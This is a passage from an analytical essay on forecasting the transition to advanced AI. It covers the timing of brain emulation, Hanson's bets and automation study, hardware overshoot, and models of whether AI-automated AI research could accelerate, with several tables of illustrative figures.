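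Faster analysis does not speed up the slow physical work. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Suppose emulation needs 24 years of analysis and 6 years of growing, slicing and imaging tissue, with no overlap between the two (these figures are invented). AI that did the analysis a hundred times faster would cut the total from 30 years to 6.24, and instant analysis would save only about three more months.

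The 2026 memo estimates how long the physical work would take with superintelligent AI in charge.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 |
| Scanning and emulating a mouse to test the method | 2–4 |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 |

The first stage is slow because laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want at least two batches. The stages mostly have to follow one another, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total. The author considers about six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic. The shorter times would require roughly $10 billion of equipment.

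The memo's author doubts that even a superintelligence could find a much faster way to scan a brain. The information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres across, and no known method can read it from a living brain. This is a reasonable guess given known physics, but people have often been wrong about what cleverer inventors could not do.

A lag of about a year also assumes that somebody is willing to pay for an em. If the first human-level software is no better than good human scientists and costs as much to run, emulation could take decades longer.

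### A borrowed date

An invented lag shows what this does to the forecast. Suppose emulation would arrive on its own path in 2064, the median of Sandberg's main model, or ten years after human-level software, whichever is earlier:

T_emulation = min(2064, T_software + 10).

The table adds a shorter lag, also invented, for comparison.

| Human-level software | Emulation with a ten-year lag | Emulation with a two-year lag |
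|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | 2032 |
| 2050 | 2060 | 2052 |
| 2060 | 2064 | 2062 |
| 2070 | 2064 | 2064 |

Even if a forecaster knew that emulation's own path led to 2064, uncertainty about software would leave emulation's arrival date uncertain. If software could arrive at any time from 2030 to 2050 and emulation followed ten years later, emulation could arrive at any time from 2040 to 2060. Better data on microscopes would not narrow this range, because all twenty years of it come from uncertainty about software. If the lag could be anything from one year to twenty, emulation could arrive at any time from 2031 to 2064, the latest date because emulation's own path would get there by then.

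The list of technologies that emulation requires is most useful for predicting when it will arrive if it arrives without much help from advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that opinions differ but that researchers tend to expect the first human-level AI to come from a route other than emulation. If they are right, most of the uncertainty about when emulation will arrive comes from uncertainty about progress in software. This weakens the case for thinking that emulation's arrival is easier to predict.

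Decisions about AI would then affect emulation too. In the example, a halt that delayed software from 2030 to 2050 would also delay emulation by twenty years, even if no brain laboratory closed. Present-day emulation research might matter little by comparison. According to an estimate in the 2026 memo, if human-level AI is ten years away, all emulation research before then will shorten the time from AI to emulation by only about two months.

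### If ems come first

Hanson expected brain emulations ("ems") to arrive before human-level software. Some of his readers accepted this order but thought ems would then produce human-level software within hours, leaving no age of ems worth studying. He replied by measuring the remaining distance to human-level software in doublings of the economy.

1. At past rates, software needs two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Call it three.
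2. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings.
3. Economic growth comes mainly from innovation, and software progress is one kind of innovation. If different kinds keep their relative speeds, software still needs twenty doublings when the economy grows faster.
4. If ems arrive when software is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain.
5. An em economy might double every month, so those ten doublings would take ten months.

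Hanson expected ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling of the em economy, so they would experience the ten months before software caught up as at least a thousand years. He thought the interval could last twenty doublings, because an em economy can grow by making more ems, which does nothing to improve software. Ems might speed up AI research by studying their own brain circuits, but he doubted that this could bring the interval below five doublings.

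The readers objected that brain emulations would make superb AI researchers. A million of them, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher and running a million times as fast, would make research go 100 billion times faster if only a thousand average people had worked on AI until then. At that rate, three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson replied that an em running a million times as fast costs at least a million times as much, so this team would cost as much as a trillion ordinary ems. The em economy would have to grow enormously before it could afford them. He added that the same researchers could also speed up most other kinds of innovation, which would keep software's relative pace about the same, and that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research. He also argued that research has diminishing returns. In some fields where people have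 measured it, progress grew roughly with the square root of the number of researchers.

Applied to the 100-billion-fold increase, the square root alone stretches a tenth of a second to only about eight hours, far short of the ten months, so Hanson also needs the point about cost. Suppose 150 years of software progress remain when ems arrive. To finish in one month, research would have to go 1,800 times as fast, which takes 1,800², or 3.2 million, times as many researchers. Starting from a thousand, that is 3.2 billion human-speed ems, nearly as many workers as the world employs now. Finishing in ten months would take only 32 million. An early em economy might well spare 32 million workers for this research, but probably not 3.2 billion. Hanson's reply is therefore convincing against an interval of hours but much less so against one of several months.

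The weakest part of his case is the starting figure of three centuries. By his own method, the interval is

(years of software progress remaining ÷ 15) × the em economy's doubling time.

With monthly doublings, this gives ten months if 150 years remain, one month if 15 years remain, and ten days if five years remain. Anyone who thinks human-level software is close should therefore expect a very short age of ems, even if ems arrive first.

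### An em in a world of advanced AI

The 2026 memo concludes that brain emulations will arrive after human-level AI and have little effect on the transition. Its author expects human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. The memo also assumes that emulation would otherwise take until at least the mid-2040s, that funding for it will stay modest, and that AI will not stall just after it becomes good enough to help build emulations.

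Cost is the main reason the author expects ems to matter little. At the memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour to run an em, an hour of the em's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed. That is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour the author assumes for a senior professional. AI that transforms the economy must cost about the same as human workers or less, so ems would also be far more expensive than AI. Buyers would want an em only when they needed a particular person.

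Engineers might close much of this gap by training a smaller network to imitate the em. The memo cites an estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second could be enough for the brain's mental work, hundreds of times fewer than the memo's own simulation needs. But nobody knows whether the smaller network would still think like the original after months or years, and AI would presumably keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Hanson's later view is that mental work varies enough to leave ems some jobs whenever they arrive. He could be right, but this seems to require tasks at which ems are far better than AI.

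The assumption about order looks safer than the one about funding. The author accepts that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on emulation would bring it forward considerably, but doubts that anyone will do so before human-level AI exists. Participants in the 2023 workshop discussed such an effort because they hoped that minds copied from people would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Duettmann and Sandberg noted that the plan depends on AI not arriving very soon. A long worldwide halt to AI development would give the plan more time, but the memo gives only a 1% probability that both ems are useful for safety and countries agree to such a halt.

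The memo's figures are rough, and its author used Anthropic's Claude extensively to calculate them. But even if the memo overestimates the running cost tenfold, ems would still be more expensive than most professionals.

### Two bets on ems

Hanson has bet on his view at least twice. In the earlier bet, he backed emulation and Joshua Fox backed software, at even odds. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 is worth when they settle. They will settle when machines of at least human-level general intelligence first control more computing power than ordinary people do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if minds based on emulations control the larger part of the machines' share. In doubtful cases, they will ask whether the winning minds are closer to a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals at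 the time of the bet.

Hanson explained that complex systems such as cities, languages and legal codes are extremely hard to rebuild from scratch. The economy is adapted to countless details of human minds, so he expected minds that inherit those details to beat minds that must reinvent them. Large language models fit this reasoning surprisingly well, but they inherited human detail from writing rather than a brain scan, so under the terms they would probably count in Fox's favour. Hanson may have been right that machines with inherited human detail would win, but wrong about how they would get it.

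Robin Hanson's later bet, with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, is about which route contributes more to economic output. They will judge it once the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, falls below 10%. In October 2024, 71 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance. Forecasters on the site gave him a 1% chance of winning another bet, that the GPT series of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

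The bet with Barnett may stay open for a long time. In June 2026, the 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* had a median of March 2072, with a range from August 2043 to 2197. Ems could therefore arrive well after human-level software but before the bet is judged. If software arrived in 2050 and ems followed after the hypothetical ten-year lag, ems would have twelve years to overtake it before the median date. Hanson can win without ems coming first, but only if they end up producing more than all other AI.

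## Forecasting the transition instead of the arrival date

Both bets are about which route will reach human-level machine intelligence first, while Hanson's 2015 proposal was about the years before either does. He had mostly left this transition out of his earlier work because he expected it to be abrupt. In the outline of *The Age of Em* that he included in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, the transition is one of four topics in the twentieth of 23 chapters. Most of the other chapters describe a settled society of ems, including its cooling systems and rituals. For software, he wrote that he "may focus more" on what happens before and during the transition, while still describing the world afterwards.

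He had a practical reason for wanting to know how AI will develop. Safety measures that work in every situation can be expensive, and people who know which situation they will face can often choose cheaper ones. The transition probably matters more for this purpose than the settled world after it, because people will have to choose most of the measures before the transition ends.

### What a transition forecast predicts

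People can forecast several features of the transition separately. The forecasts in this table are invented.

| What to predict | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of mental work that machines do | 40% in 2040 |
| Rate of growth | The world economy doubles in five years instead of fifteen |
| Time from partial to full automation | Machines take eight years to go from 10% of mental work to 90% |
| Number of leading actors | At least four companies stay within a year of the best one |

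The share of work done by machines depends on how one counts it. If machines do 90 of a firm's 100 kinds of task, but the other ten account for half its wages, machines do 90% of the work counted by tasks and 50% counted by wages. Hanson counts by income. In an Overcoming Bias post on why some technologies replace others, he noted that more than half of the world's income still went to human brains, far more than computers and software cost.

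Forecasters also need to separate what machines could do from what they are doing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts AI research as automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. Companies might go on employing people to do the research for years after that, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. A forecaster could correctly predict when AI research becomes automatable and still be badly wrong about when companies automate it.

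### One paper and no book

Open Philanthropy hoped its grant would lead to a book by Hanson on AI as software. Its public record of the grant lists his progress on the book as a question for follow-up but includes no answer, and the book does not seem to have appeared. Hanson had also planned to write rough "production functions" for software, which are equations relating inputs to outputs, for use in standard economic models.

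In a more modest paper, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs that a transition had already begun. It came out in December 2019, seven months after the last year in the grant's budget. Scholl and Hanson thank Open Philanthropy for financial support, so the paper probably belongs to this grant, although they don't name one. It also fits Hanson's interests at the time. That September he had told AI Impacts that he would like to see more work tracking the automation of American jobs, as a possible proxy for progress in AI.

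Scholl and Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They tested how well various factors predicted those reports, including pay, employment, two published ratings of jobs' vulnerability to automation, and 251 job features from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Pay, employment and the ratings explained about 15% of the variation. The best 25 job features explained about 55%, and the other predictors added little. The strongest feature was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work.

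Scholl and Hanson found that the same job features predicted automation throughout the twenty years, whereas a new kind of automation ought to reach new kinds of jobs. The average reported level of automation had not changed significantly, although jobs had become more suitable for automation, by enough to raise the average level by about a third of a standard deviation. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or workers. *Economics Letters* published a shorter version of their paper in 2020.

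Despite the large totals, there were fewer than two reports per job on average, so Scholl and Hanson could often compare only one early report with one late one. The experts' standards may also have changed. An expert in 1999 might have called a bank clerk's job highly automated, while an expert in 2019 might have called a much more automated version of it average. Hanson concedes in *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, that if standards changed like this, automation may have increased greatly without showing up in the data.

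The study's data also end before companies sold large language models. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, reporting that five more years of data made little difference. That extends the result to about 2024, when most offices had only just started to try these models.

Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers have little to fear if an automation revolution comes, since past automation did not predict job losses. This seems too strong, because in their data machines took over parts of jobs and people did the rest. In a transition to machines that do nearly all mental work, people would eventually have very little left to do.

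### Late software and idle computers

Job data can show that a transition has begun, but not how sharp the rest will be. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that the sharpness depends on what has been holding AI research back. They started from a popular argument that computers as powerful as a brain will soon be cheap, and that human-level AI will follow within a few decades.

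They doubted that cheap computers would be enough. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Some insights may be impossible to hurry. Ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, because each experiment depends on the results of the last.

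If computing power is the constraint, the first human-level program will need about the largest machine that anyone can afford, leaving little capacity for extra copies. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as computing power does. If software is the constraint, computers will keep improving for years after they are powerful enough to run the program, creating a hardware overshoot. On the slower trend in the 2008 emulation roadmap, the price of computing falls tenfold every 6.36 years. At that rate, if a machine could just run one copy in 2030, a machine at the same price in 2050 could run about 1,400.

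Sandberg concluded that anyone who expects human-level software soon should expect a fairly slow and predictable transition. He found it hard to see how anyone could argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. The reasoning also applies to brain emulation, where his later model produced the largest overshoots when neuroscience arrived late.

Hanson argued that a gradual transition would follow centuries of waiting, a combination that Sandberg found hard to defend. He can reasonably defend it, because Shulman and Sandberg's late scenario requires a program that does little until the last insight arrives. If human-level software is instead the sum of many tools, people will put each tool to work on the latest computers as soon as it exists, and few computers will sit idle until the last one is built. The disagreement therefore depends on how lumpy software progress is,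 meaning how much of it comes from a few large insights rather than many small tools.

Large neural networks don't quite fit the reassuring case either. Companies train them on about as many chips as they can afford, as Sandberg expected of early AI. But training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, so even an early arrival would come with some overshoot, because the chips that trained the first human-level model could run a great many copies of it as soon as training ended.

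Sandberg thought a late, sharp transition would be the dangerous kind, because most societies would be unprepared and the leading project would be tempted to neglect safety. Hanson gave nearly the opposite advice, based on his own forecast. He thought people worried about AI could reasonably wait for clearer signs of trouble, and he told AI Impacts that preparing too early is like asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. That advice is sound only if the signs come well before the trouble, which depends on whether progress can suddenly speed up.

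### When software improves software

Hanson's proposal included estimating the cost and value of nearly human-level AI, "especially regarding the task of software engineering in similar systems". Software engineering may be the most important task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI that automates AI research might develop better AI, which would develop better AI still. It could do this on existing chips by improving training methods and network design, so nobody would have to wait for new factories.

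Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *Q* the total research done so far, and let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to efficiency. Then

*A* = *Q*^*r* and d*Q*/d*t* = *kA*,

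where *k* is a constant. For *A* to double, *Q* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but research now goes twice as fast. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

At *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% more time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

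| *r* | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16.2 | 39.4 | 53.5 |
| 0.9 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 6.3 |

A forecaster could watch this process for years without learning whether it was speeding up. After three years, efficiency would be about seven times its starting level if *r* were 0.9 and about nine times if *r* were 1.1. Published estimates of how fast AI software improves differ by much more than that. Yet efficiency would take 46 years to double twenty times if *r* were 0.9, and 12 years if *r* were 1.1.

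The value of *r* also affects how many leading actors there will be. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart and learn nothing from each other. When the leader finishes its first doubling, its software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. By the end of the leader's tenth doubling, the ratio has grown to 2.6 if *r* is 1.2, or shrunk to 1.02 if *r* is 0.7. Hanson assumed that no single actor would dominate, and an *r* well above 1 would make that less likely.

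*r* cannot stay above 1 forever. At *r* = 1.2, for example, infinitely many doublings would fit into just over nine years. The model does not predict when *r* would fall. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the case for an explosion of machine intelligence rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. Anyone who assumes that *r* will stay above 1 for ten doublings should explain why.

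### Guesses at *r*

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency to be tripling every year, meaning that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did a year before. Research staff and computing for experiments have each been roughly tripling too. This gives

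*r* ≈ ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1,

which is about the least helpful answer a forecaster could get, because it sits exactly on the boundary.

An online comment, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, uses different figures. In its estimate, staff numbers double every year, but people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so research labour grows only 1.6-fold, or 0.7 of a doubling. Software efficiency grows three- to fourfold in the same time. If it grows 3.5-fold, or 1.8 doublings, *r* would be about 2.6 (1.8 ÷ 0.7), assuming labour caused all of the improvement.

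But hardware has also been growing about fourfold a year, and it accounts for some of the progress. If labour accounts for a share *s* of the progress, its *r* is 2.6*s*, which is below 1 when *s* is less than 39%. Nobody knows what *s* is, so a probability of roughly 50% that *r* is above 1 seems reasonable.

Davidson, whose earlier model of the transition was the source of the 0.7 figure, replied that he would now use about 0.4 and that there is very little evidence for any particular value. A lower figure means that research labour has grown less than it seemed, so each unit must have achieved more. It also reduces what extra AI researchers would add, but by less, because some of the added labour can come from running AI faster instead of running more copies. Davidson thought the change made a runaway loop slightly more likely.

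He also questioned the credit given to hardware. Experiments have to get bigger as the best models do, so the number of experiments near that scale may not have grown at all. If it hasn't, and only experiments near that scale are useful, labour deserves more of the credit. Davidson suspected that the complications about computing might cancel out.

### A model with three links

The example with *r* assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. In their model, Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two measurable links.

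1. People, computers for experiments and computers running AI combine to produce research effort.
2. Research effort improves software efficiency, with a return of *r*.
3. More efficient software, together with the computing power used for training, makes AI models more capable.
4. More capable models add to research effort.

They describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Progress can keep accelerating without any more staff or chips if

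*r* × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1.

The last elasticity is the best measured. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index and treat each extra point as a fixed proportional rise in capability. This gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. That seems roughly right, since the index should then rise by 16 to 18 points a year if efficiency triples annually and training compute grows four- to fivefold, and Epoch AI reports about 14.

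With *r* at 1, the remaining elasticity must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. This means a model that scores one point higher must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports by AI engineers that this gain has been around 9% since coding agents (programs that write and test code with little supervision) came out. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating under its own power, but that the gain has been rising and might cross the threshold soon.

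At 9%, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 50%. If companies stopped hiring people and buying chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before. Companies are still doing both, so progress can continue at its present pace or faster, even though the effect of efficiency gains on research effort is too weak to sustain that pace alone.

Because the condition multiplies three numbers, an error in any of them can change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast efficiency improves. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year and nothing else in the model changed.

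| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* | Productivity gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | No |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | No |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% | No |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |

If the highest published estimate, which is tenfold, is correct, this model implies that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. That estimate may well be too high, and the published estimates measure different things, but a forecaster who relied on the model would have to choose which one to use.

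The 9% is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate it, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. This number compares the value of making a model more capable with the value of running more copies. To get 9%, companies would have to spend 30% to 60% of their research budgets on running AI. To get 15%, they would have to spend at least half, and with the lower multiplier even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

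Companies publish almost nothing about this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If so, the two methods give very different estimates. Engineers may be overestimating how much AI helps them. The multiplier could also be too low, because it combines two older studies of different tasks and models.

### What the laboratories count

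AI companies' own figures all show increases, but they measure different things. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic put the figure at roughly 4 in the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview. Favaro and Clark, also of Anthropic, reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI wrote in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

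Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, think the trend is clear but the sizes are hard to interpret. Eight times as much code does not imply eight times as much progress, since a long program may do no more than a short one. If engineers reported that AI had quadrupled their productivity when it had only doubled it, an estimate of the return from each index point would be twice the true value.

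A share can't exceed 100%, so the one that rose 100-fold in six months must have started at 1% or less. It may have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would affect the model very differently. Rapid growth in this kind of spending also means that research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year. If efficiency has not sped up to match, *r* is below 1.

In direct tests of AI as a researcher, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a piece of code run faster, but they usually fail at complicated debugging. This unevenness could produce spurts of progress that soon end. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it ten times cheaper again only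 cuts the total to $50.5 million. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first saving would greatly overestimate the second.

Better data would not be hard to collect. Ideally, companies would give their teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they have experience allocating these resources.

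### Fast research in a slow economy

Outside the laboratories, AI has so far had little measurable effect. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firms' productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. If by "productivity" they meant output per worker, they expected AI to reduce employment by about 0.6%.

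Output figures may miss some of the benefit of software that has not reached human-level intelligence. Researchers asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up chatbots, and estimated that users gain far more than AI companies earn. Sales therefore understate the software's value, though they may still show how quickly that value is growing. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year.

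Workers can also slow adoption. A reader of Hanson's blog had spent years writing programs to automate parts of jobs, including air traffic control and genome analysis. He said that people who felt threatened had put an end to every one of these programs. Executives could therefore be right about the next three years even if AI improves very quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap between the laboratories and the rest of the economy. AI may improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as speeding up code, but more slowly at most other work. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that are useful in AI research, so in principle it could accelerate for some time with little effect on law firms and hospitals, until the gains spread to other work or ran out.

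This is a problem for Hanson's argument. He expected the value of unfinished software to make the transition gradual and so easier to forecast. Sales, surveys and job data track how far AI has spread through the economy, and a forecaster may predict the next few years well by extrapolating them. But these trends could stay smooth while research inside a few companies began to accelerate, leaving forecasters with little warning of what came next.

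Companies can spend what better models earn on more chips and data, which they use to build still better models. This loop can run inside a single company without any visible effect on the wider economy. Investors currently fund most of AI companies' spending, however, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect. To tell whether AI research was about to accelerate, an investor would need to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI, and no company publishes that.
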